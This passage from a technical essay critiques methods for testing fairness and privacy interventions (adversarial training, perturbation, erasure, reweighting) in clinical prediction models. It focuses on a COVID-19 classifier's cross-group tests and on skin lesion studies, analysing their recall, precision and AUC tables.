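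Clipping can add to the problem because it shortens long gradients, and patients whom the network predicts badly tend to have longer ones. Suppose the data has 90 men, whom the network predicts well, with gradients of length 0.8, and 10 women, whom it predicts badly, with gradients of length 4. If each group's gradients all point the same way, the men's add up to 72 and the women's to 40. With a clipping limit of 1, the men's total stays at 72 but the women's falls to 10, so the women lose most of their influence on training even though the network has more to learn from them.

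The same risk would apply to any small group whose disease looks different from the majority's, such as men in a hospital with few male patients, or people with a rare form of a disease in any hospital. If men and women show the disease in the same way, the pattern learnt from 90 men also works for the 10 women, and the extra loss for women could be close to zero.

### Does the argument require a cross-test?

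The first four steps support comparing every group's results with and without the intervention, but they don't by themselves justify training on one group and testing on another. Evaluating each group separately would have revealed the missed diagnoses in the blood-marker example and the extra errors about women in the census data.

The stronger reason for a cross-test is that a model's fairness on familiar data often failed to predict its fairness at other hospitals. The example from Zhao and colleagues shows that a model can look perfect on one population and fail completely on another. Testing on a group that is missing from the training data provides an unfamiliar population without requiring a second hospital. Whether that population is the right one depends on the conditions in which the model will be used. Someone worried about a hospital with different equipment would learn more from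 that hospital's data than from training on one sex and testing on the other.

The fifth step is also too narrow because it singles out methods that alter representations. Private training changes only the gradients, yet it can harm a small group more than a large one. Methods such as gradient reversal can do damage more directly, which is a good reason to test them first.

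## The COVID-19 study that cross-tested a privacy method

Rohanian and colleagues cross-tested gradient reversal on their COVID-19 classifier in a study published as a preprint in January 2022 and in a journal that December. Their adversarial and baseline models performed almost identically on groups missing from the training data. This result favors the method only if the adversarial model actually hid the information it was trained to hide, and the study's evidence for that is weaker than its evidence on performance.

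### Patients and networks

The data cover adults who arrived as emergencies at four Oxford teaching hospitals between November 2017 and March 2021. The 3,081 positive cases were confirmed by PCR, and the 112,121 negative ones date from before December 2019. Rohanian and colleagues excluded patients who came during the pandemic and tested negative or had no test, because early testing was patchy and swab tests miss about 30% of infections. They then discarded most of the negatives to get equal numbers of positives and negatives, but the published precision figures are consistent with about one third of patients being positive.

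Using old negatives makes the labels more reliable but also creates a possible shortcut. If a hospital replaced its blood analyser in early 2020, for example, a network could separate positives from negatives partly by detecting which machine analysed the blood. A cross-test between men and women wouldn't reveal this, because the shortcut would work equally well for both.

The baseline model is a small network with three fully connected layers. The adversarial model adds three adversaries during training, which try to predict the patient's sex, age group (split at 64) and ethnicity (white or non-white) from the hidden representation. With λ = 2, the encoder minimises

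L_disease − 2 × (L_sex + L_age + L_ethnicity)

Each adversary's loss therefore has twice the weight of the disease loss, and the three together have six times the weight. Both models trained for 15 passes through the data with the same learning rate, so the length of training can't explain a difference between them. The third model, which uses perturbation training, needed 30 passes.

Rohanian and colleagues accept that using two categories per attribute is too simple. They argue that it makes the attacker's job easier, so a method that works here is also likely to work with finer categories. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an adversary that only has to separate people under 64 from people over 64 does little to make the encoder hide whether someone is 70 or 90.

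The researchers set each model's threshold by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They aimed for a high recall, 0.8 ± 0.07, because a patient whose infection was missed could go home untreated or infect others on a ward. Every published result is the median of three runs, and the variation between runs is not reported.

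In ordinary cross-validation, with both sexes and all ages and ethnicities in the training data, the AUC was 0.8623 for the baseline, 0.8571 for the perturbation model and 0.8553 for the adversarial model. Adversarial training lowered the AUC by 0.0070 from the baseline.

### The six cross-tests

Rohanian and colleagues expected some loss of this kind, because the encoder has competing goals, and considered it justified as long as it was not "massive", a term they didn't define. They used the cross-tests to examine their other concern, that the adversaries might make the model generalise poorly to particular groups. They didn't cross-test the perturbation model, which they thought was less at risk.

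For each cross-test, they pooled all the Oxford data, trained on one group and tested on the other. The labels in their table are easy to misread. Most readers would take "m2f" to mean training on men and testing on women, but the paper defines it as training on females and testing on males. The table below applies that definition to all six labels:

| Label | Trained on | Tested on | Recall, baseline | Recall, adversarial | Precision, baseline | Precision, adversarial | AUC, baseline | AUC, adversarial |
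|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2m | Men | Women | 0.6876 | 0.7130 | 0.7401 | 0.7310 | 0.8435 | 0.8452 |
| m2f | Women | Men | 0.6720 | 0.6947 | 0.7520 | 0.7405 | 0.8403 | 0.8389 |
| n2w | White | Non-white | 0.6771 | 0.6971 | 0.7428 | 0.7281 | 0.8406 | 0.8397 |
| w2n | Non-white | White | 0.6802 | 0.7037 | 0.7442 | 0.7302 | 0.8424 | 0.8428 |
| o2y | Younger | Older | 0.6873 | 0.7019 | 0.7449 | 0.7344 | 0.8449 | 0.8435 |
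| y2o | Older | Younger | 0.6716 | 0.6922 | 0.7425 | 0.7238 | 0.8379 | 0.8364 |

If the definition is a mistake, the training and test groups in every row are swapped. That would affect a claim about which group is harder to predict, but not the comparison between the two models, because both models in a row have the same training and test groups.

The AUCs all lie between 0.836 and 0.845. The adversarial model's AUC is higher in two directions and lower in four, by at most 0.0017. Its largest loss is 0.0015, when it is trained on older patients and tested on younger ones. Recall is higher for the adversarial model in all six directions and precision is lower, as would happen if its threshold were slightly more lenient.

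Rohanian and colleagues conclude that the results "clearly indicate" no damage to generalisability in any of the six scenarios. The figures support this for AUC, but there are no confidence intervals to show how large a loss could have gone unnoticed.

### The drop from ordinary testing

Both models did worse in the cross-tests than in ordinary cross-validation:

| | Ordinary AUC | Average cross-test AUC | Drop |
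|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8623 | 0.8416 | 0.0207 |
| Adversarial | 0.8553 | 0.8411 | 0.0142 |

The adversarial model scores 0.0070 below the baseline in ordinary testing and 0.0005 below it in the cross-tests. Its drop is therefore 0.0065 smaller, but this does not show better generalisation, because the model is no better than the baseline on unfamiliar groups.

The two drops also aren't cross-group gaps, because calculating those would require within-group results, which the study doesn't report. The ordinary models trained on all patients, so they had more data as well as examples of both groups. A model trained on one sex had about half of the patients, and one trained on non-white patients had about a third.

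Oddly, the performance loss from adversarial training nearly disappears in the cross-tests. The differences are small enough that this may be chance. It may also be because every training patient in a cross-test belongs to the same group, so one of the three adversaries has no group differences to learn from.

### Results at other hospitals

The models' results at three other English hospital trusts are a useful comparison, because there too the patients differed from those in the training data. These patients all came during the pandemic, so a network that had only learnt to recognise old records should have done badly. Here are the AUCs of the models trained in Oxford:

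| Tested in | COVID-19 cases | Baseline | Adversarial | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 624 | 0.8643 | 0.8586 | 0.8531 |
| Bedfordshire | 209 | 0.8608 | 0.8506 | 0.8115 |
| Portsmouth | 2,002 | 0.8567 | 0.8527 | 0.8173 |

The baseline did about as well as in Oxford, which eases the concern about the old negatives. The adversarial model's AUC was 0.004 to 0.010 lower than the baseline's at all three trusts. According to the abstract, the hold-out and external results confirmed "no impact" on generalisability, but "little impact" would be more accurate.

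The perturbation model lost 0.049 in Bedfordshire and 0.039 in Portsmouth. Bedfordshire had few cases, but Portsmouth had about 2,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation there. The loss may have nothing to do with sex, age or ethnicity. Still, this model transferred worst to new hospitals, and it was not cross-tested because it seemed safe, so its performance on an unfamiliar group of patients is unknown.

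### What the attackers could recover

To measure privacy, Rohanian and colleagues trained attackers to predict each attribute, first from the patients' measurements and then from the baseline's hidden representation. They then applied the second set of attackers to the two altered encoders. These are the attackers' AUCs:

| Attacker receives | Sex | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results and vital signs | 0.910 | 0.888 | 0.674 |
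| Baseline representation | 0.693 | 0.813 | 0.627 |
| Adversarial representation | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.511 |
| Perturbation representation | 0.519 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

Ethnicity was hard to predict even from the measurements. Rohanian and colleagues attributed this partly to errors in hospital records and partly to their decision to count patients with no stated ethnicity as non-white.

The last two rows may overstate both methods' success because the attackers never trained on the altered representations. Rohanian and colleagues designed the test this way to keep the attackers "blind" to how the new encoders store information. This assumption favors the methods, because the outsider the researchers have in mind can see the network's internals. Such a person could run measurements from people of known sex through the altered encoder and train a new attacker on the output.

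A reused attacker can also fail because the new encoder stores the same information differently. The study could have tested for this by running the same attacker on a second baseline model, trained without privacy protection from different random starting weights. If the attacker's AUC for sex had fallen from 0.69 to about 0.5 there too, the low AUCs for the altered encoders would be almost no evidence of privacy.

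The figures are somewhat suspicious. The perturbation method has no term for age, yet it seems to hide age better than an adversary trained to do so (0.472 against 0.574). The AUC of 0.457 for sex is worse than guessing, so an attacker that reversed its predictions would score 0.543.

The adversaries' accuracy fell below 50% during training and stayed there, but this doesn't show that the encoder removed the attributes either. An adversary with no information would learn to always predict the more common group, which would be right for 53% of patients on age and 68% on ethnicity. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the encoder was misleading the adversaries, perhaps by changing how it stored the attributes faster than they could adapt. New attackers might then recover some of the information the adversaries missed, as they did for Elazar and Goldberg.

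If the adversarial encoder kept most of the information in the baseline encoder, the two models were more alike than the leakage figures suggest, and their cross-test results should be similar. The small loss of AUC in ordinary testing is weak evidence that the intervention had some effect. Training new attackers on the finished encoder, including the encoders from the cross-tests, would show how large that effect was.

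### The 2023 follow-up

Four of the seven researchers later worked on *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023), which used a different kind of adversary. The task was again to predict COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, but the main aim was fairness. They wanted equalised odds, meaning that recall and the false positive rate are each the same in every group.

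The adversary tries to predict a patient's ethnicity from the model's score and the patient's true diagnosis, without seeing the hidden representation. If it succeeds, the model is giving different scores to patients of different ethnicities who have the same diagnosis. The encoder can keep any information about ethnicity that doesn't affect the score in this way, so the method gives little protection against an attacker who can see inside the network. It also puts less pressure on the encoder to discard medically useful information.

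The researchers also changed the loss. With L_P for the loss in predicting COVID-19, L_A for the adversary's loss and α for the adversary's weight, the main network minimises

L_P + L_P / L_A − α·L_A

The middle term is meant to push training in the right direction at the start. If L_P is 0.6 and the adversary is doing well, with a loss of 0.2, the term is 3. Once L_P has fallen to 0.3 and the adversary's loss has risen to 1.5, the term is only 0.2, and the formula is close to the usual one.

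Yang and colleagues kept seven ethnic categories, including "mixed", "other" and "not stated", instead of two. They trained on Oxford patients from before the pandemic and from its first wave, and tested on 72,223 later patients in Oxford and at the same three outside trusts. They measured fairness by the standard deviation of recall across ethnic groups and, separately, that of the false positive rate, where zero would mean perfect equality.

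| Tested in | AUC, baseline | AUC, adversarial | Spread of recall, baseline | Spread of recall, adversarial | Spread of false positive rate, baseline | Spread of false positive rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.0387 | 0.0224 | 0.0574 | 0.0539 |
| Portsmouth | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.0490 | 0.0480 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.0985 | 0.0975 | 0.0510 | 0.0387 |
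| Bedfordshire | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.0964 | 0.0954 | 0.1039 | 0.0970 |

The spread of recall fell clearly in Oxford, but by only 0.001 at the other three trusts. Even the Oxford result is fragile, because some groups are tiny. The Oxford test data included 51 Chinese patients, of whom four or five would have had COVID-19 at the overall prevalence of 8.8%. Detecting one more case would raise that group's recall by at least 20 percentage points, which could change the spread by more than the reported improvement.

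A smaller spread could also come from levelling down, and the main results don't show whether it did.

In a second experiment, the adversary was trained to identify the patient's hospital trust. AUC was 0.905 for the baseline and 0.902 for the adversarial model, and the spread of recall between trusts fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173. All four trusts were in both the training and the test data, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform at a fifth. Yang and colleagues don't report training on one group and testing on another for either experiment, so their results can't confirm the 2022 result, but they add evidence that adversarial training can leave overall AUC almost unchanged.

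### Cross-tests of other methods

Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, used the same comparison for a method that is supposed to improve transfer between groups. Their models predict which American patients with diabetes will be back in hospital within 30 days. The method generates artificial patients to fill out the training data and trains the encoder to favour patterns that should hold in any group. They trained on one racial group at a time and tested on the other three. Each cell gives the AUC of the baseline, followed by the AUC with the full method:

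| Trained on | Tested on African American patients | Tested on Asian patients | Tested on Hispanic patients | Tested on white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American patients | not reported | 0.644, 0.670 | 0.685, 0.711 | 0.627, 0.631 |
| Asian patients | 0.546, 0.546 | not reported | 0.557, 0.575 | 0.529, 0.536 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.593, 0.598 | 0.586, 0.641 | not reported | 0.583, 0.589 |
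| White patients | 0.628, 0.647 | 0.662, 0.723 | 0.627, 0.669 | not reported |

AUC never falls, and the average gain is about 0.022. So changing the representation can improve a model on an unfamiliar group, at least when the change is designed to do that. The two largest gains are on Asian patients, but the data include only 641 of them. As in the COVID-19 study, the within-group results are missing, so the gains could come from better models overall rather than better transfer.

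For models trained on Asian patients and tested on African American patients, the privacy method raised accuracy from 0.112 to 0.448, while AUC stayed at 0.546. The method moved scores across the classification threshold without ranking patients any better, so accuracy alone would have suggested a large improvement.

Lu and Xu also compared their method with five published ones, which did worse than guessing in nearly every train-test direction, with AUCs as low as 0.338. Their own plain baseline always scored above 0.5. The researchers most likely ran the five established methods incorrectly, since all of them did so consistently badly, so only the comparison with the baseline is of much use.

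A cross-test can also check an ordinary model. *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning* reports an AUC of 0.800 for a model trained on white adolescents and tested on non-white ones, and 0.815 in the reverse direction. At a threshold of 0.5, recall was 0.618 in the first case and 0.393 in the second. The study used no fairness or privacy method, so these results can't show whether one damages a model, but they do show that reporting only AUC can hide a large difference in recall.

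The closest parallel to the COVID-19 study is work on skin lesions that also combined single-sex training with an adversary. The first version, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024), used λ = 5 and five random data splits. It found that the adversarial network did about equally well on both sexes after training on women only, but still did better on men after training on men only.

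Raumanns and colleagues dropped the significance tests from the expanded 2026 version, saying that they had too few observations and that readers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. They also tested the networks on two other image collections. There, the adversarial networks trained mainly on women did better on women than on men, although they had performed equally well on both in the original collection.

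The paper treats the single-sex experiments as stress tests of the training process, on the grounds that a network can't unlearn an attribute that never varies in its training data. If that is right, the adversarial network trained only on women performed equally well on both sexes for some reason other than the removal of information about sex, such as the difference in software.

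## Whether the intervention still acts when the training data hold one group

Training on one group can disable the intervention that a cross-test is supposed to examine. If every patient in the training data is a woman, an adversary that predicts sex is always right if it outputs "female", and the encoder has no information about sex to remove. The adversarial model then trains almost exactly like the baseline, so the two will get similar results on men whether or not removing information about sex damages a model.

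### The adversary's gradient

Take an adversary with a single layer. It multiplies the hidden representation h by its weights u, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total, a = u·h + b, into a probability p that the patient is a woman. When every patient is a woman:

- the adversary's loss is L_adv = −ln p
- the gradient for b is p − 1
- the gradient for h is (p − 1)u, which the reversal layer turns into λ(1 − p)u before it reaches the encoder

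Since p − 1 is always negative and every weight moves against its gradient, b rises at each step. The encoder's updates may lower u·h for a while, but they can't change b, so an adversary that ignores h altogether can still bring p as close to 1 as it likes. The loss and the gradient then both shrink towards zero. With λ = 2, these are the gradients for an entry of the representation with an adversary weight of 1:

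| Adversary's total, a | Probability of "female", p | Adversary's loss | Gradient reaching the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

If the data included men, b couldn't keep rising, because every man would push it back down.

How quickly the gradient fades depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. But even the early gradient doesn't train the encoder to hide sex. It points along u, which starts as random numbers. Without any men in the training data, the adversary can't learn which entries differ between the sexes, so the early steps just move the encoder a little in an arbitrary direction.

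One common check on an adversary does not detect this problem. Dang and colleagues compared their adversary's loss with the loss from a prediction based only on each group's share of the data. With one group, that reference loss is zero, so an adversary that is right about everyone is also at chance level, which would normally suggest that the encoder hides the attribute. They also retrained with a small λ to see whether the adversary could beat the reference. That check would reveal the problem, because the adversary's loss cannot fall below zero.

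Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues attached a sex predictor to their skin lesion network but set λ to 0, so no gradient from it reached the encoder and it was in effect an inactive adversary. In two such experiments, the AUC for men was 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the baseline, and the AUC for women was 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.90 for the baseline. In a study of that size, a difference of 0.02 between an adversarial model and its baseline can therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

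The other adversarial loss, based on the correlation between predicted and true sex, instead becomes undefined when the training data contain only women. Computing a correlation means dividing by the standard deviation of each variable, and the standard deviation of sex is then zero.

### What the COVID-19 cross-tests examined

The adversarial COVID-19 model had three adversaries, for sex, age group and ethnicity. When Rohanian and colleagues trained it on women only, the sex adversary had nothing to learn, so the encoder's objective was in effect

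L_disease − 2 × (L_age + L_ethnicity)

The same happened to the age adversary in the two age cross-tests and to the ethnicity adversary in the two ethnicity cross-tests. Each of the six cross-tests therefore had two working adversaries instead of three, and lacked the one for the attribute on which the training and test groups differed.

The cross-test from women to men therefore shows whether hiding age and ethnicity among women makes the model worse on men. That is a risk because the encoder might discard a blood value that reveals a woman's age but would help diagnose a man. The test doesn't show whether hiding sex makes the model worse on the other sex, though most readers would expect a sex cross-test to show that.

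The omission may matter most in the age cross-tests. Age was the attribute attackers could best recover from the baseline's representation, so the age adversary probably had the most information left to remove.

When the researchers trained on the full Oxford data and tested at other hospitals, all three adversaries were active, and the adversarial model's AUC fell further below the baseline's than in any cross-test. A weaker intervention in the cross-tests would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the hospitals.

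A leakage test on the encoder trained only on women could answer part of the question. If a new attacker can tell the sexes apart as well with this encoder as with a baseline encoder also trained only on women, the intervention has not hidden sex.

### Other interventions

What happens to other methods depends on whether they use the group label:

| Method | Effect when everyone in training is a woman |
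|---|---|
| Gradient reversal for sex | Gradient fades to zero |
| Removing the difference between group averages | Undefined |
| LEACE formula | Leaves every representation unchanged |
| Reweighting by sex and outcome | Every weight equals 1 |
| Perturbation training | Acts as usual |
| Differentially private training | Acts, but with a different balance of noise and data |

The simplest linear erasure subtracts the direction between the women's average and the men's average, and with no men there is no second average. The proofs in *LEACE* accordingly assume that every group makes up some share of the data. Its formula still gives an answer, though, because it uses the covariance between each entry of the representation and the attribute. If z is 1 for everyone, then

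Cov(x, z) = E[x·1] − E[x]·1 = 0

The formula has no direction to remove, so it returns x unchanged. A program could therefore run without an error, erase nothing and report no damage in the cross-test.

Reweighting also reduces to ordinary training. An example from group g with label y gets the weight P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y). With only one group, P(g) is 1 and P(g, y) equals P(y), so every weight is 1.

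*FairFed* (2021) reports this effect in federated learning, where several data holders train a shared model without pooling their records. In one experiment, two holders had census records of women only and three had records of men only. When each holder calculated weights from its own data, the model was about as unfair as with no intervention. Calculating weights from all the holders' data reduced the difference in recall between the sexes by 15%, and the paper's own method reduced it by 27%.

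A cross-test could use this solution by calculating the weights on both sexes before removing the men. In the earlier reweighting example, sick women had a weight of 2. Healthy women would get 0.89, so the network would train as if 20% of women were sick instead of 10%. The reweighted model would tend to give higher scores than the baseline, which changes recall and precision at a fixed threshold even if both models rank patients equally well.

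Perturbation training and differentially private training never use the group label, so they still act when the training data hold one group. A cross-test of the COVID-19 study's perturbation model would therefore have kept the intervention active.

The cross-test has other weaknesses for private training. Halving the number of patients while keeping the same batch size and number of steps puts each patient's record in twice as many batches, so the same level of protection needs more noise. More importantly, a training set with only women has no male majority, so it can't reproduce the extra harm that noise can do to a small group.

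### Skin lesion models trained on seven mixes

Raumanns and colleagues recognised in their 2026 study that a network can't unlearn an attribute that never varies in the training data. They also trained on five mixtures of the sexes, so their results show what happens both when the adversary works and when it doesn't.

They chose the images by linear programming, a method for finding the largest selection that meets exact conditions. Every training set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and the share of women was 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100%. For each mix they made five random splits, and within a split they tested every network on the same 1,264 images, half from each sex.

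They compared three training strategies, all built on the same standard image network:

- The baseline only classifies lesions.
- The adversarial network also has a sex predictor, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
- The "reinforcing" network has a sex predictor too, but its encoder learns to help it.

Seven mixes, five splits and three strategies make 105 training runs. Overall performance was similar for all three strategies, with scores between 0.79 and 0.85. This is how AUC differed between the sexes:

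| Women in training data | Baseline | Reinforcing | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Better on men | Better on men | Better on men |
| 5% | Better on men | Better on men | Better on men |
| 25% | Better on men | Better on men | Better on men |
| 50% | Equal | Equal | Small difference or none |
| 75% | Equal | Equal | Better on men |
| 95% | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 100% | Better on women | Equal | Equal |

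The paper shows the AUCs for each sex in box plots but doesn't list the values, so the table gives only the direction of each difference.

The adversarial network looks better than the baseline only in the bottom row, where the training data were all female and its adversary had nothing to learn. With 75% women, the adversary could learn, but the adversarial network favoured men while the baseline treated both sexes equally. We would not expect this if removing information about sex had produced the equal result in the all-female case.

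The adversarial network's different software may explain that result, but it can't explain why the reinforcing network, which ran in the same software as the baseline, was also equal after all-female training. The reinforcing network's sex predictor has the opposite aim from an adversary, but with only women in the training data, neither had anything to learn. The likely causes are therefore things the two networks share, such as extra layers or settings that the researchers had tuned for the baseline, or chance across five splits.

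The 2024 version of the study, also by Raumanns and colleagues, covered five mixes, without the 5% and 95% cases. Its abstract makes a stronger claim, that the adversarial model "eliminates sex bias in cases involving only female patients". That may describe the scores accurately, but adversarial learning is unlikely to explain them. The reinforcing network had no significant effect on the difference between the sexes in 2024, but in 2026 it performed equally well on both sexes after all-female training. This change suggests that the single-sex results are not very stable.

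The 2026 paper proposes that the reinforcing network needs enough women in the data for its sex predictor to work. The predictor's AUC supports part of this:

| Women in training data | AUC for predicting sex |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.644 |
| 25% | 0.682 |
| 50% | 0.732 |
| 75% | 0.691 |
| 95% | 0.612 |

With 5% women in the training data, the predictor gave women a roughly 98% probability of being men, and with 95% women it was about equally wrong about men. But the network performed better on one sex only with the male-heavy mix. A weak predictor therefore can't be the whole explanation, especially since the baseline, which has no predictor, had no gap with 95% women either.

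### Designs that keep the intervention active

Several other designs keep the sex adversary working, but most do so by showing the model something of the test group or by asking a different question. Here is how they compare when the protected attribute is sex and the original plan was to train on women and test on men:

| Design | Does the intervention act? | What the model sees of the test group |
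|---|---|---|
| Train on women only | No | Nothing |
| Train the encoder on both sexes, the final layer on women | Yes | Measurements and diagnoses |
| Train on women, but give the adversary both sexes | Yes | Measurements only |
| Train on 95% women and 5% men | Weakly | A few complete records |
| Leave out one of several groups | Yes, for the remaining groups | Nothing |
| Cross on another attribute, such as hospital | Yes | Nothing |

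**Freezing the encoder.** *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) describes training an encoder with an adversary, freezing it, and then training an ordinary classifier on its output using new data. Researchers can adapt this procedure for a cross-test by training the encoder on both sexes and the classifier only on women. They would do the same with a baseline encoder and test both classifiers on men.

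Training the final layer on one sex and testing it on the other can reveal an encoder that represents the disease differently for each sex. Suppose a sick woman's representation is (1, 0), a sick man's is (0, 1), and every healthy person's is (0, 0). A final layer trained on everyone uses both entries and makes no mistakes. A final layer trained only on women doesn't learn to use the second entry, because it is 0 for all of them, so it misses every sick man.

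The drawback is that the encoder has already trained on men's diagnoses, so the test only measures how well the final layer transfers. The test also tends to favour the intervention, because an encoder that successfully hides sex can't store the disease so differently for men and women. The result on men could therefore be good even if the encoder had lost medical information for both sexes. The women-to-women result helps to detect this loss, because it would fall.

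Researchers can compute the disease loss on women only and still give the adversary measurements from both sexes, leaving out the men's diagnoses. Gradient reversal was originally used this way, to adapt a model to a new kind of data that has no labels. Linear erasure allows something similar because it needs group labels but no diagnoses. Researchers can train the encoder on women, run men's measurements through it, use data from both groups to calculate what to erase, and retrain the final layer on women.

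Of these designs, this one is closest to the original question of whether hiding sex makes a model worse on the sex whose diagnoses are missing from its training data. But without men's diagnoses, nothing prevents the encoder from making sick men look like healthy women, a failure that wouldn't occur in a hospital with diagnoses for both sexes. A bad result would therefore need a second test before anyone could attribute it to the intervention.

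If the training data are 95% women and 5% men, an adversary that knows only these proportions gives every patient a 0.95 probability of being a woman. Its error is 0.05 for each woman and 0.95 for each man, which adds up to 9.5 per 100 patients, compared with 50 when the sexes are balanced. If the adversary's weights are the same size in both cases, the encoder therefore receives about a fifth as much gradient from the adversary as it would with balanced data, and each man contributes much more of it than each woman.

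The sex predictor's AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 in the two 95:5 mixes show that a network can still learn something about sex when only 5% of the training examples come from one sex. However, these AUCs come from the reinforcing network, which was trained to keep that information. Raumanns and colleagues did not measure how well the adversarial network's predictor worked.

Making the missing group 5% of the training data can also remove the problem the test is meant to detect. The baseline did better on women when trained only on women, but equally well on both sexes when 5% of the training patients were men. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat a rare group and a missing group as separate problems. They trained over 10,000 models using 20 methods and found that the methods helped weaker groups under some kinds of change in the data but not others. So a method that does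 no harm when 5% of the training patients are men may still do harm when none are.

If an attribute has four categories and the training data leave one out, an adversary still has three to tell apart. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) used this design, without an intervention, for models that find faces in photographs. The researchers left out one perceived ethnicity at a time, kept the number of training images equal and averaged three runs. Recall for Black faces was 0.835 when Black faces were left out, 0.857 when Asian faces were left out and 0.865 when Indian faces were left out. Recall for Asian and Indian faces showed no similar drop when those groups were left out.

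Adding an intervention to the same design would show whether hiding the differences among the remaining groups harms the group left out. It wouldn't show the effect of hiding membership of that group, because the adversary was never trained on it. The results for faces also suggest leaving out each group in turn, since leaving out only Asian faces would have shown no loss.

Researchers can split the training and test data by one attribute and hide a different one. For example, they can hide sex while training in one hospital and testing in another, or while training on some ethnic groups and testing on the rest. In *FADE*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) hid gender and tested on race groups that were not in the training data. Their method generates artificial training data with less information about gender, and they report gains in both fairness and accuracy on the new groups.

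The COVID-19 cross-tests fit this description if we ignore the adversary that had nothing to learn. Training on women and testing on men is still a sound test of hiding age and ethnicity. A study with several protected attributes can therefore report its cross-tests this way without retraining, as long as it names the attributes the model was actually hiding.

### The tested model and the deployed one

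Even when the intervention works, each cross-test trains a new network on part of the data, whereas a hospital would normally deploy one trained on everyone. The new network has different weights and usually a different threshold, and a value of λ that suited the full data may be too strong or too weak for one group. The cross-test therefore gives evidence about the training method under harder conditions but does not measure the deployed model.

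The two models can fail in different ways. A network trained only on women may do badly on men because its training data included none, a problem the deployed network won't have. The deployed network may have learnt to hide sex by moving most of its errors onto the smaller group, as in the blood-marker example. A network trained on one sex can't do this during training because there is no second group to move errors onto.

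The deployed network therefore needs its own leakage test and its own results for each group, alongside those of a baseline trained on the same patients. Freezing the encoder makes the cross-tested model more like the deployed one. If the hospital plans to use that same encoder, the cross-test covers the part of the network that the intervention changed, and only the final layer is newly trained.

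## Reading small shifts in recall, precision and AUC

In the COVID-19 cross-tests, the adversarial model had higher recall than the baseline, lower precision and specificity, and almost the same AUC. The intervention can look like an improvement or a harm, depending on whether one considers only recall or only precision. Together, these results suggest that both models rank patients about equally well and that the adversarial one flags slightly more of them.

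### More patients flagged

The row labelled "f2m" is for models trained on men and tested on women. Here are its results as counts, for 1,000 women with COVID-19 and 2,000 without:

| | Baseline | Adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 688 | 713 | +25 |
| False alarms | 246 | 267 | +21 |
| Women flagged | 934 | 980 | +46 |

About 74% of the women flagged by the baseline have COVID-19, but only about 55% of the 46 extra women do. Flagging them too raises recall and lowers precision, as lowering the threshold usually does. Across the six cross-tests, recall rose by 0.015 to 0.025, specificity fell by 0.009 to 0.016, and precision by 0.009 to 0.019.

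When two models are tested on the same patients, the usual readings are:

| Recall | Specificity | Precision | AUC | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Down | Level | More lenient threshold |
| Down | Up | Up | Level | Stricter threshold |
| Down | Down | Down | Down | Worse ranking of patients |
| Down | Up | Up | Down | Worse ranking and a stricter threshold |
| Up | Down | Down | Down | Worse ranking and a more lenient threshold |
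| Down | Level | Down | Level | Worse at this threshold, better at others |
| Level | Level | Level | Down | Worse at other thresholds |
| Level | Level | Changed | Level | Different test data, or an error |

The last row can't occur with the same patients, because recall, specificity and prevalence together determine precision.

The perturbation model's results in Portsmouth fit the fourth row. It was worse than the baseline, but someone comparing only precision would have preferred it. Its recall was 0.640 instead of 0.699, so it found about 118 fewer of the 2,002 cases, and its AUC was 0.039 lower. Its published precision was higher (0.758 against 0.744), as was its specificity (0.894 against 0.876).

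A real improvement can also produce mixed results. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, including each person's group as a model input generally improved predictions when group membership carried extra information, but recall often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse.

Thresholds don't show which model is more lenient. In ordinary cross-validation, Rohanian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.155 for the baseline, 0.167 for the adversarial model and 0.046 for the perturbation model, but recall was between 0.733 and 0.736 for all three. The perturbation model gives lower scores, so it needs a lower threshold to reach similar recall.

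The researchers had aimed for a recall between 0.73 and 0.87, and all twelve cross-test results fell below that range. Average recall was 0.679 for the baseline and 0.700 for the adversarial model, although the two had been almost equal in ordinary testing. The adversarial model's threshold may carry over slightly better to an unfamiliar group, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Comparing models at equal recall

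Researchers who have every patient's score can remove the effect of the threshold. They can set each model's threshold so that it finds, say, 80% of the cases in the test group, and then compare the number of false alarms. They can also set the thresholds to give every model the same share of false alarms, and then compare how many cases each finds. Ideally, they choose the thresholds using patients from the same demographic group who aren't in the test set, because choosing them on the test patients can make the results look slightly too good.

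A good write-up reports both this comparison and the original cross-test. Making recall equal tests only how well the models separate sick from healthy patients at that level of recall. The original cross-test carries thresholds over from the training group, so it tests the whole procedure, including whether the threshold still works.

The COVID-19 study's figures give rough limits on how many false alarms a lower threshold would add, though it doesn't publish individual scores. As a threshold falls, each new case usually brings more false alarms than the one before. In the f2m row, the baseline found its first 688 cases with an average of 0.36 false alarms each. Finding the remaining 312 would mean flagging up to 1,754 more healthy women, or 5.6 for each case. To match the adversarial model's 713 cases, the baseline would therefore produce between 9 and 143 more false alarms, for a total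 of 256 to 389.

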